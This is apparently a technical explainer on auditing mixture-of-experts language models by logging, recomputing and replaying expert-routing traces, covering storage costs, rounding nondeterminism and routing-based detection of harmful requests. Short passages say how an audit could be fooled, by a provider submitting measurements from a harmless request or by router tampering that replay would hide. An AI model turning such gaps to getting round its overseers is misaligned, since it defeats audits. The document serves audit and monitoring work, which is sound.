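# Reconstructing computation paths in AI systems after the fact and detecting anomalous routing

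## What a computation path is and what an auditor asks of it

A computation path is the ordered list of the parts of an AI system that processed a particular input. In many current systems, the path varies with the input. A large language model may send each word through only a few of its internal subnetworks, and the company that runs the model may send each question to one of several models or machines. An auditor investigating an answer, perhaps because it contained private data or a regulator asked about it, may want to know which path the input took and whether that path was ordinary. Engineers can log the path as the system runs, rerun the same input and observe the path it takes, or infer the path from side effects such as hardware activity.

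Most of the research is on mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, because their computation paths consist of discrete choices that a program can record.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It represents each token as a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into a token's hidden state, and a feed-forward network then transforms each hidden state separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the standard form of this network as $W_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$, two matrices of learned weights with a function between them that sets negative numbers to zero.

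An MoE layer holds many such networks side by side, the experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. The attention step stays common to all tokens, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes the design, and developers may replace the feed-forward network in some layers or in all of them. A small learned component, the router, decides which experts run. In most open models, according to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), the router is a single linear map. For token $t$ at layer $l$ with hidden state $h_{l,t}$, it produces one score per expert:

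$$s_{l,t} = W_l\, h_{l,t} + b_l$$

The layer then keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores:

$$S_{l,t} = \mathrm{TopK}(s_{l,t},\, k)$$

Each selected expert $i$ gets a gate weight, which sets its share in the result. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ROUTESCAN*, a paper on auditing MoE models from hardware signals, use the common form in which the weights of the selected experts add up to one:

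$$g_{l,t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{l,t,i}}}{\sum_{j \in S_{l,t}} e^{s_{l,t,j}}}$$

The output of the layer is the weighted sum of what the selected experts $E_{l,i}$ compute, plus the output of any experts that always run:

$$y_{l,t} = \sum_{i \in S_{l,t}} g_{l,t,i}\, E_{l,i}(h_{l,t}) + \sum_{j} E^{\mathrm{shared}}_{l,j}(h_{l,t})$$

The experts in the last term are called shared experts, and some models have none. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes their purpose as capturing features common to all text so that the routed experts can specialise. Shared experts contribute to the answer, but they run for every token, so an auditor learns nothing about a particular input from the fact that they ran.

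If a layer has four experts and $k = 2$, and the router gives one token the scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, only experts 1 and 2 run. Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$, their gate weights are about 0.73 and 0.27.

The routing margin is the gap in score between the last expert selected and the best one left out, here 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Top-k selection can turn a tiny numerical change into an abrupt change in which experts run. If a rounding difference raised expert 3's score and lowered expert 2's by slightly more than 0.25 each, expert 3 would run in place of expert 2 and receive over a fifth of the gate weight.

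Some models depart from this recipe in ways that matter when reading a log. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) point out in *Mixture-of-Experts*, an explainer from the Vector Institute in Canada, that some models compute the gate weights over all experts and then simply drop the unselected ones. In the example, the weights would then be 0.61 and 0.22, and the missing 0.17 would shrink the layer's routed output, so the scores of experts that never ran would still affect the result.

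Some routers depart further from this scheme by selecting experts with one number and weighting them with another. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the open model Kimi K3 efficiently, describes such a router. It uses a sigmoid function to convert each score to a value between 0 and 1, adds a correction specific to each expert, and picks the experts with the highest sums. It then computes the gate weights from the sigmoid values without the correction. For the four scores above, the sigmoid values are 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27. If expert 3 has a correction of 0.15 and the others have none, expert 3 ranks above expert 2, with 0.77 against 0.73. The gate weights become 0.59 for expert 1 and 0.41 for expert 3. An auditor who had logged only the uncorrected values would see that the router chose expert 3 over the higher-scoring expert 2, and might take this for a fault.

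Such corrections are usually meant to spread work evenly across experts. Without any balancing, a router in training tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest never learn much. ElKady and colleagues note that balancing sends some tokens to an expert that is not their best match.

### The routing trace

Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, defines a routing event as a triple: layer, token, expert. All the events of a request together form its routing trace:

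$$R = \{(l, t, i) : i \in S_{l,t}\}$$

This is the simplest form of an MoE model's computation path. It omits the scores, gate weights and margins, which an engineer can save alongside the trace, though this takes more storage. It also doesn't record what each expert does. "Expert 17 at layer 9" identifies a position in a table. Nobody designed that expert to handle law or arithmetic, and any role it has emerged during training.

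The same word can produce different routing events in different sentences, because the router works on the hidden state, which already contains context. ElKady and colleagues measured how much content affects routing in Qwen3-Omni, a model with 48 MoE layers that takes audio, video and text. For each kind of input, they compared the sets of experts activated across 13 video topics. The average overlap between topics was 0.97 over the first 28 layers, where 1 means identical sets, and 0.88 over all 48. In that model, the early part of a trace mostly reflects whether the input is audio, video or text, and the topic shows up later.

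### How many models route this way

ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* claims that every major open-weight frontier model released in 2025 and 2026 is an MoE transformer ("open-weight" means anyone can download the trained parameters). An engineering newsletter is weak evidence for a universal claim, but research surveys lend it some support. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 families as sharing a design that selects the top k of many small experts for each token. Outsiders have less evidence about closed commercial models, though Lv and colleagues count Google's Gemini among the MoE families.

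The number of experts per layer has grown quickly. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open model of this kind, ran 2 of 8. *MoRE* (2026) lists 2025 models with many more, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (4 of 128), Kimi K2 (8 of 384) and Qwen3-Next (10 of 512). Small models also use experts. *SLEM* (2026) describes OLMoE, a fully open research model that runs 8 of 64, and LFM2-8B, which has two dense layers at the bottom and 22 MoE layers above them.

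*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that model series, gives 384 routed experts per layer for the larger version, the same number as Kimi K2. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3, also released in 2026, lists 896 per layer. The length of a single token's trace is the number of MoE layers multiplied by the number of routed experts that run per token.

| Model | MoE layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Routing events per token | Source |
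|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 128 | *SLEM* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 256 | 6 | 1 | 258 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 384 | 6 | 1 | 366 | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 1,472 | Kimi |

A prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about 1.5 million routing events in Kimi K3. The choices are also very specific, since OLMoE can pick from about 4.4 billion sets of eight experts at each layer.

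In the first three layers of both DeepSeek-V4 models, a fixed hash function chooses the experts instead of a learned router. The function maps a token's number in the vocabulary to a set of experts, so anyone who has the tokens and the function can work out those 18 events per token in the table without running the model. These choices have no margin. By contrast, even the amount of computation per token varies in LongCat-2.0, also from 2026. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* lists its expert count as "dynamic" and its active parameters as 33 to 56 billion.

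### Prefill, generation and batches

A model handles a request in two phases. During prefill it processes all the tokens of the prompt, before producing any output. During generation it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token passes through all the layers before the next one can follow. Avinash labelled every event in his traces by phase. The distinction matters because the prefill part of a trace depends only on the prompt and the model, while the generation part also depends on which tokens the model produced. Most services draw these partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can differ by a word, after which their traces describe different texts.

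Many methods use only prefill, and many use counts in place of the full trace. Counts are more compact but don't record which token went to which expert. The expert load is the number of a request's tokens that went to a given expert. In a prompt of $T$ tokens, the loads at each layer add up to $T \cdot k$. A 100-token prompt in OLMoE therefore yields 800 assignments per layer, and the useful information is how they are distributed over the 64 experts. Normalising the loads within each layer and joining them into one vector gives a routing signature.

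The serving engine, the software that runs the model for users, usually groups requests into batches to keep the hardware busy. Each token in a batch has its own set of selected experts, and the machine has to fetch the weights of every expert that any token needs. *The Limits of Speculation* (2026) measured how the number of experts grows in a technique where a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. The median pass used 12.1 distinct experts per layer with one drafted token and 30.2 with ten. A hardware log that shows only which experts were active in a pass therefore mixes the paths of several tokens and, when requests are batched, of several customers.

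Batching can also change a path. Some systems cap the number of tokens an expert accepts per batch and drop or divert the excess, so another user's request may keep a token from reaching its assigned expert. The mainstream design in 2026 avoids dropping tokens, which removes this problem.

### Dense models and whole services

In a dense model, every token goes through every part, so the list of what ran is the same for all inputs and an auditor learns nothing from it. When people speak of a path in a dense model, they mean the parts that most influenced the output, and identifying those parts takes a separate method.

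A service also makes choices outside the model. Before any layer runs, software may pick a model for the request and then a server holding a copy of that model, and it may change its pick partway through. For example, the footnotes to Kimi's benchmark results report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs. This presumably means that another model took over. If so, crediting the score to Claude Fable 5 alone gets the path wrong for about a third of the tasks. Each request involves few such events and they are easy to record, but a complete routing trace of one model would not contain them.

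### Four questions about a path

An auditor can ask what ran, why the router chose it, whether the choice was unusual, and whether the record is accurate. Evidence that answers one of these questions may leave the other three unanswered.

What ran at each layer for each token is a matter of fact. The routing trace is the set of these facts, including expert loads.

An auditor needs more than the trace to explain why the router chose those experts. The scores and margins show how close each decision was, and the correction terms show whether load balancing changed it. The scores are computed from the hidden state, which depends on all the earlier text and layers. An auditor may also want to know what would have happened on another route. An ordinary run cannot show this because, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* notes, the unselected experts never execute, so someone has to run the model again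 with a different choice.

Whether a path was unusual depends on what it is compared with. A Welsh prompt may look unusual among English prompts but normal among other Welsh text. Researchers who build detectors for unusual or harmful requests mostly report their success as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Lv and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.91 for harmful requests on topics that were not in their detector's training data.

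AUROC doesn't account for how rare the positive cases are, which can matter more than the score in a deployed service. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a detector that flags 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones will raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. An unusual path is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it is rarely enough to count as a finding.

Whether the record is true depends on the people and machines that produced it. In the scheme Lv and colleagues propose, a regulator audits after the fact and sees only hardware measurements that the service provider collects and passes on. The scheme assumes that the provider follows the protocol. However good the detector, a provider could pass the audit by submitting measurements from a harmless request in place of those from a harmful one. The regulator never sees the prompt, so it could not expose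 the swap by running the model again.

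## Recording routing decisions and what it costs

The most direct evidence of a computation path is a log that the serving engine writes while the model runs. The open-source engines SGLang and vLLM can already produce one for MoE models. The main use so far is reinforcement learning, where a serving engine generates answers and a separate training program runs the same text through the model to update its weights. Small numerical differences between the two programs can make the routers choose different experts the second time. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed recording the experts chosen in the first run and forcing the training program to use them. An auditor can use the same records, with some additions.

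### From the router to the response

According to the September 2026 version of the code documentation for vLLM's *routed experts capturer*, the router in every MoE layer produces a table with one row for each token in the batch and k expert numbers in each row. The capturer copies this table into a buffer on the GPU. After the pass through all the layers, the engine copies the buffer to CPU memory, where the scheduler (the part of the engine that decides which requests run next) stores each token's numbers. When a request finishes, the scheduler collects the rows that belong to it.

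Some fast GPU programs choose the experts and run them in a single step, so the table can't be read in between. Such a program has to write out the expert numbers itself, and vLLM raises an error if it can't. When several GPUs share the work, the table may also contain tokens from another GPU's requests, so the capturer has to select the right rows. It handles four possible layouts and stops with an error if the table fits none of them. A bug in this selection could attach one customer's routes to another customer's request, and the result would look plausible because every number in it would still refer to a valid expert.

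SGLang returns its record along with the generated tokens. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), RadixArk's report on its reinforcement-learning software, the record is an array of 32-bit integers with dimensions (tokens − 1) × layers × k. A text of 32,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers and k = 8 takes about 60 MB. The last token has no row because the model generates it but never processes it as input. Each row lists the experts that processed that row's token, and the same pass produces the next token, so the experts that ran in the pass that produced token 500 are listed in row 499.

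*Routed Experts Replay*, the guide for version 0.21.0 of the other engine, vLLM, describes two arrays, one for the prompt and one for the generated text. They are separate because several answers to one prompt can share a prompt trace. vLLM returns the arrays only when the request ends. The operator has to switch recording on in advance, so an auditor can't count on having a log of an incident. RadixArk left recording off in its own demonstration run.

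Recording slows the engine only slightly. In vLLM's tests, recording reduced throughput by about 2% and used 14 MB of extra memory per GPU, and scores on a set of school mathematics problems did not change. Ma and colleagues measured 3.45% more time per token, but their figure covers a whole training loop, including the forced second run.

The records can have gaps. In vLLM 0.21.0, if the engine interrupts a request to free memory and resumes it later, it drops the routes collected so far and returns an empty field without explanation. The newer design reads out the routes when it interrupts a request, which should prevent most of this loss. When a small model drafts tokens and the large model rejects some of them, vLLM also removes the rejected tokens' routes from the record. Experts still ran for those tokens, so a hardware log of the same request would include activity missing from the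 routing trace.

Zeros in positions without data can also be mistaken for the choice of expert 0. With k = 8, a simple check catches this, because a router never picks the same expert twice for one token, so a row of eight zeros is impossible. The check fails for a model like the one that Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, where a zero is a valid entry because the router selects only one of 16 experts in each layer.

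### What the expert numbers leave out

A list of expert numbers is useless without the exact tokens it refers to. Saving the text isn't enough, because software may split it into different tokens later. If a word that was originally one token becomes two, every later row in the list is off by one. *Miles v0.1* therefore describes a server that saves the original token numbers together with the routes and the probability of each generated token.

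The auditor also needs to know which version of the weights was running, since retraining can change what expert 17 does. A service with many machines may run two versions at once during an update. Before an evaluation on dedicated machines, the Miles software checks that every engine reports the expected version, because a single outdated engine would silently mix results from two models.

Weights can change in the middle of an answer, at least in training. Ma and colleagues explain that the engine then usually reprocesses the unfinished text with the new weights before continuing. Each token written before the change now has two routes. The model used the first to generate the token and the second to compute the internal state that later tokens depend on. A record with one row per token can hold only one of these routes. Deployed services have little reason to change weights mid-answer,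 but vLLM may also reprocess the text when it resumes an interrupted request, and the router could then choose differently between two experts with nearly equal scores.

The routing fields of both engines contain only expert numbers. Adding margins, gate weights or router scores would take very different amounts of storage. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that Ma and colleagues studied most closely, has 48 MoE layers with 128 experts each and selects 8 per token. At 16 bits per value, the margins would take 96 bytes per token, the gate weights 768 bytes, and all the router scores 12,288 bytes. For most purposes, the margins provide the most useful information per byte. The engine should compute them before it rounds the scores for storage, because bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounds scores between 2 and 4 to the nearest 1/64, which can erase a small margin.

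Finally, anyone who wants to run the request again needs the numerical settings. Washbourne and colleagues used 16-bit arithmetic for most of their model but 32-bit arithmetic for a list of operations that included part of the router. They had to match this list in both programs before the token probabilities agreed closely enough. The settings can be hard to find afterwards. *Miles v0.1* lets an operator override the precision of individual layers. It also sets two options for a 4-bit format through environment variables, which a saved copy of the command that started the engine would not include. One of these options changes the rounded values.

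### Tokens from a cached prefix

While an engine processes text, it stores intermediate attention results for each token in the key-value (KV) cache and uses them to process later tokens. If a new request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, many engines reuse the cached results instead of computing them again. This happens with long system instructions that many requests share and with the earlier turns of a conversation. The tokens with cached results don't pass through any router during the new request, but the answer still depends on those results, and so on the experts that ran for those tokens earlier.

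The skipped share can be large. In the demonstration run in *Miles v0.1*, a model worked on coding tasks over many turns, and the cache hit rate was 96%.

vLLM has dealt with this in two different ways. Version 0.21.0 enters −1 for every cached position. The record then shows correctly what ran during this request, but in a long conversation it may omit most of the path, and the auditor has to find the earlier requests that computed the rest. The newer version files each token's routes under the token's place in the KV cache, so a request that reuses cached results also picks up the routes stored with them. Ma and colleagues describe the same approach.

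The newer record is more useful for explaining an answer because it contains the routes behind the state the model used. However, it doesn't mark which rows came from an earlier request. If a faulty GPU processed a shared set of instructions at midnight and fifty requests reused the result in the morning, all fifty records would contain the midnight routes, unmarked. Operators could avoid the confusion by logging how many tokens came from the cache and which request first computed them.

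Ma and colleagues calculate that storing these routes at 16 bits takes only 1/128 of the space of the KV cache, or about 2.5 GB of ordinary memory on a machine with eight GPUs. When the engine reuses a place in the cache for other text, the new routes overwrite the old ones, so a permanent log needs its own copy.

### Logical experts and physical copies

A router's output number identifies a logical expert, which is a position in the model's design, not a specific machine. Large services use expert parallelism, which SGLang's *Expert Parallelism* describes as spreading the expert weights over several devices, so tokens travel between GPUs to reach their chosen experts. An engine may also keep several copies of a busy expert, and LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) presents a method for dividing tokens among them. vLLM can also redistribute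 experts while the service is running, as it adds or removes capacity.

*RoutePack* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2026), an Ant Group paper on faster training, moves experts between GPUs to even out the work. Its records identify experts by logical number, so moving an expert doesn't change the trace. This helps an auditor compare requests from different days or replay a request on other hardware.

Logical expert numbers are less helpful when the fault lies in a machine. If one GPU held a corrupted copy of expert 40, the trace would show expert 40 for both good and bad answers. To find the machine, the auditor needs the placement map in force at the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a map with one copy of each expert has only 6,144 entries, and an operator can easily save a new one whenever it changes. If each expert has several copies, the map only narrows the search, and the engine would also have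 to log which copy each token went to. For up to four copies, this adds 2 bits per routing event, or 96 bytes per token.

An engine could log either kind of number, depending on where in the code it reads them. An auditor should find out early which kind it logs, for example by moving an expert to another GPU and checking whether the logged number changes.

### How much storage a full record needs

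A token in Qwen3-30B-A3B produces 48 × 8 = 384 routing events. SGLang stores each event as a 32-bit integer, which takes 1,536 bytes per token. Seven bits are enough to distinguish 128 experts and would reduce the total to 336 bytes. vLLM's newer version uses 8 bits per event for models with up to 256 experts per layer and 16 bits for larger ones.

An engineer can save a little more space by not recording the order in which the engine lists the experts. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts out of 128, so one 41-bit number can identify any choice, while eight separate numbers take 56 bits. The table compares the formats, with Kimi K3 as an example of a much larger model.

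| Format | Qwen3-30B-A3B (bytes per token) | Kimi K3 (bytes per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integers | 1,536 | 5,888 |
| 16-bit integers | 768 | 2,944 |
| 8-bit integers | 384 | too small for 896 experts |
| Fewest bits per expert (7 and 10) | 336 | 1,840 |
| One number per set of experts (41 and 113 bits) | 246 | 1,300 |

A trillion bytes is a terabyte, so each figure is also the number of terabytes needed for a trillion tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is about 1.5 petabytes at 32 bits and 336 terabytes at 7 bits. Even the 7-bit record is 84 times as large as the text, assuming 4 bytes of text per token.

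The training cluster on which Ma and colleagues measured their overhead processed about 41,000 tokens per second with this model. At that rate, it would take around nine months to process a trillion tokens, and a full log seems affordable. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would add 336 terabytes to its log daily, or about 123 petabytes a year, and its costs would depend mainly on how long it had to keep the records.

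These figures assume that the operator stores each route once. In a multi-turn conversation, every turn resends the whole history, so the same routes can easily be stored many times. If each of 20 turns adds 1,000 tokens and the engine returns the full trace every time, the log receives 210,000 rows for 20,000 distinct tokens. The vLLM function that reads out routes accepts a starting position, so software can skip the rows it already has. At a cache hit rate of 96%, the operator would then need to store new routes for only 40 billion of a trillion prompt tokens, or about 13 terabytes at 7 bits. But the records would then depend on each other. If the operator deletes the record of the request that first computed a shared prefix, every later request that reused that prefix loses part of its recorded path.

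### Cheaper records

An operator who can't keep everything could save the expert loads of each request, full traces for a random sample of requests, or only the routing choices with small margins. The sizes below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B and assume 1,000-token requests.

| Record | One request | A trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace at 7 bits | 336 KB | 336 TB |
| Choices with the smallest 10% of margins | 40 KB | 40 TB |
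| Expert loads at 16 bits | 12 KB | 12 TB |
| Full trace for 1% of requests | 336 KB or nothing | 3.4 TB |

The load record contains one count for each of the 6,144 experts, so its size doesn't depend on the length of the request. It is larger than the full trace for requests under about 37 tokens and about 900 times smaller for a request of 32,768 tokens. Shen and colleagues build such a record for every text in a training batch, and their data suggest that loads preserve information about content. They compared load profiles for mathematics, code, science and logic tasks on a distance measure where 0 means identical routing. Profiles of the same kind of task differed by 0.03 to 0.05 between batches, while profiles of different kinds differed by 0.12 to 0.24. The profiles were totals for each GPU over many texts, so the result doesn't show that the loads of a single request reveal its subject.

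With loads alone, an auditor can still check whether a request's overall routing was unusual, but can't replay the request or find out which experts processed the token that began a leaked phone number. Short anomalies are also hard to detect in long requests, because a strange passage of 20 tokens in a request of 20,000 accounts for only 0.1% of the assignments in each layer.

Totals over all traffic take even less space. SGLang has server commands to start, stop and save a record of the expert distribution. Such a record could show that an expert received unusually heavy traffic on a given day, but it couldn't link this to a customer or a prompt. If no log exists, the GPU thread counts that Lv and colleagues use may be a rough substitute.

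Random sampling preserves every detail of a few requests. It works well for learning what normal routing looks like or noticing a fault that affects many requests. If a fault affects 300 requests and the operator records 1% of all traffic, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If someone complains about one particular answer, the chance that the sample includes it is 1%. Such complaints are the most common reason for an audit, and sampling fails for them unless another system flags suspicious requests for full recording as they run, before the engine discards the routes.

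The margin-based record works only if the auditor can run the model again. A second run should repeat the choices with wide margins, so the record needs to store only the near-ties. The 10% in the table is an illustration based on Ma and colleagues' finding that about 10% of router decisions differed between their serving engine and their training program. Some of those decisions may have had wider margins, because one changed choice alters the hidden state that later routers receive. The engine would also have to calculate the margins, which the existing recording functions don't do.

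This record omits most routing choices, so an auditor has to fill them in from a second run and assume that the model made the same choices the first time. If the operator has deleted the prompt or the old weights, the auditor can't recover the missing choices. If someone had tampered with the router so that it chose the wrong expert by a wide margin, the record would not show it, and a second run on clean weights would fill the gap with the experts that should have run.

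## Recomputing a path after the event

If an operator kept the tokens of a request but not its routes, an auditor can run the tokens through the same weights again and record which experts the routers select. In exact arithmetic, this would recover the original path, because the router scores depend only on the tokens and the weights. On real hardware, the second run usually selects some different experts. Rounding causes most of these differences, and their number depends on how closely the second run matches the conditions of the first.

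### How rounding changes an expert

Language models mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which it adds the terms. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme case in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

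A router score is a long sum of products, so it has the same problem. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and two experts are candidates for the last place in a layer. Each score is the sum of three terms.

| | Exact score | Added left to right | Last two terms added first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 | 1.008 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Expert B: 0.004 + 0.003 + 1.00 | 1.007 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
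| Expert selected | A | B | A |

Expert A should win by 0.001, but it loses if the computer adds from left to right. Three digits is close to the precision of bfloat16. GPU programs usually keep their running totals in a more precise format, so a single sum is rarely this far off, but small errors carry over from layer to layer.

If the layer runs two experts and the other one has a score of 2.00, the expert selected from this near-tie gets a gate weight of 0.27. A difference in the third digit therefore replaces over a quarter of the layer's routed output with that of another expert. An error of the same size would change a dense layer's output only slightly, because a dense layer doesn't choose between experts.

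Thinking Machines Lab argues that the programs involved in ordinary use of a language model avoid additions whose order depends on timing. For such use, the lab therefore rejects the popular explanation that the order of additions changes between runs because GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

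The main cause is the batch size. A GPU program, called a kernel, divides its work according to the shape of its input. When the batch has many tokens, each core can compute whole sums by itself, but when it has few, the kernel may split each sum among the cores to keep them all busy and then add the partial totals. The lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, where each result was a sum of 4,096 products as large as a million each.

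The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which neither the user nor the auditor controls. An auditor who reruns a request on an idle test machine runs it in a batch of one, while the original may have shared its batch with dozens of other requests.

Other requests can also change where the engine cuts a long prompt into chunks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an engine that processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time and receives two prompts of 6,000 tokens each. The first chunk holds all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the first prompt had been shorter, the cut in the second would have come later, and the attention step would have grouped its sums differently.

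A different GPU model or software version can change the results too. An outside auditor is likely to have both.

### Reprocessing the recorded answer

The auditor shouldn't ask the model to answer the question again, because the new answer may differ even at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large MoE model. According to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers. Chugh's blog post on the same test, *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, adds that all the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued one way and 8 another.

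*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, examined what happens after two runs of the same request diverge. Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model, answered 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal batching, with 512 tokens per answer. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. Once a token differed, most pairs had almost no further run of matching tokens. Beyond that point, the new routing trace is not evidence of the original path.

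The auditor can make the model process the original tokens at every position by feeding in the prompt and the recorded answer together as one prompt. This is much faster than generating the answer again, because the model handles many tokens in parallel. However, the original engine produced the answer one token at a time. Because the new pass processes many tokens at once, its kernels may group their sums differently, and some tokens will still go to different experts.

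### How often the routers disagree

Ma and colleagues measured the remaining disagreement. They used SGLang to generate answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 20 million answer tokens in total. They then ran the same tokens through the same weights in Megatron, a training program, and compared the experts selected in each run.

About 10% of the router decisions differed. For 94% of tokens, at least one of the 48 MoE layers used a different set of experts, and there were about six differences per token on average. An auditor who recomputed these paths with Megatron would therefore have recovered the complete path for only about 6% of tokens.

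The recomputed trace may still be mostly right, since a decision counts as different if even one of its eight experts changed. If each differing decision swapped a single expert, nearly 99% of the individual routing events would match. That would be accurate enough to estimate a request's expert loads, but not to prove that a particular expert processed a particular token.

The mismatches also aren't spread evenly over the tokens. If each of the 48 decisions had an independent 10% chance of differing, the share of tokens with at least one difference would be

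$$1 - 0.9^{48} \approx 0.994$$

If mismatches were independent, only 0.6% of tokens would keep their full path, a tenth of the share that did. Error rates that vary between layers can't explain the gap, because for the same average rate, uneven rates leave even fewer tokens untouched. The mismatches must cluster in certain tokens. One likely reason is that one changed expert can cause several more changes in later layers. Some tokens may also have more near-ties than others.

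These figures compare two different engines. Two runs of SGLang would use the same kernels and would probably agree more often, but Ma and colleagues did not report that comparison. A single engine isn't fully repeatable either. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, notes that operators often turn off the kernels that would make an engine repeatable, because those kernels reduce throughput. The 10% figure is therefore most relevant to an outsider who recomputes a path with other software, and it probably overstates the problem for an operator who still has the original engine.

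Routing disagreement can be much lower when both runs use precise arithmetic. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, compared integer and 32-bit floating-point versions of two MoE models. On a 32-token test, 4 of 512 router decisions differed in OLMoE, and 32 of 480 in the first 16 layers of the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. The sample is tiny, but the results are consistent with coarse 16-bit rounding causing many of the mismatches in ordinary engines.

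A wrong setting can cause far more mismatches in routing than rounding does. Language models add a small constant when they normalise the hidden state, to avoid dividing by zero. OLMoE's configuration file didn't state this constant, and an early version of Karim's software used 0.000001 where the reference used 0.00001. As a result, only 45.5% of the router decisions matched. An auditor who finds disagreement on this scale should check the configuration before suspecting tampering.

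### Forcing the recorded choices

When a record of the routes exists, the second run can follow it. Ma and colleagues call their version of this method Rollout Routing Replay, or R3 ("rollout" is the term in reinforcement learning for a generated answer). At each layer, the second run computes the hidden state and the router scores as usual. It then ignores its own top k and runs the recorded experts, $S^{\mathrm{rec}}_{l,t}$. The gate weights come from the new scores:

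$$g^{\mathrm{replay}}_{l,t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{l,t,i}}}{\sum_{j \in S^{\mathrm{rec}}_{l,t}} e^{s_{l,t,j}}} \quad \text{for } i \in S^{\mathrm{rec}}_{l,t}$$

In the three-digit example, if the original run selected expert A with a score of 1.01 but A scores 1.00 in the second run, recomputation would replace A with B. Replay keeps A, and its gate weight moves only from 0.271 to 0.269. The layer's output barely changes, so later layers receive nearly the same input as in the original run.

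Ma and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing the probabilities that the two programs gave to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_x \mu(x) \log \frac{\mu(x)}{\pi(x)}$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the probability of token $x$ in the serving engine and $\pi(x)$ is its probability in the training program. The divergence is zero if the two agree on every token. If the engine gives two tokens 50% each and the training program gives them 52.7% and 47.3%, the divergence is about 0.0015. Summing over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so Ma and colleagues estimated the divergence from the tokens the engine had generated, by averaging $r - 1 - \log r$, where $r = \pi/\mu$ for each token.

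| Model and method | Estimated KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, routers choose afresh | 0.0015 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, recorded experts replayed | 0.00075 |
| Qwen3-8B, a dense model | 0.00064 |

Replay removed nearly 90% of the gap between the MoE model and the dense one, and reduced the share of tokens with large probability differences about tenfold. The dense model is only a rough comparison, because it differs from the MoE model in more than its lack of routers. Still, the result suggests that inconsistent routing caused most of the extra disagreement, and that ordinary rounding caused most of what remained.

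Matching the precision of the two programs can reduce the remaining difference between them. Washbourne and colleagues did this for ZAYA1-8B and, when they also used replay, measured a KL divergence of 0.00013 over 128 prompts with 16 answers each. This figure is not directly comparable with those of Ma and colleagues because the models and texts differ.

Replay lets an auditor reconstruct the hidden states and expert outputs behind an answer. It can't show that the record is true, because the second run uses whatever experts the record lists, and a false record would just produce a different computation. The auditor should also log which experts the routers would have chosen in the second run, and by what margin. Disagreement between the record and the routers is normal when the experts' scores are nearly tied, but a recorded expert that loses by a wide margin needs an explanation.

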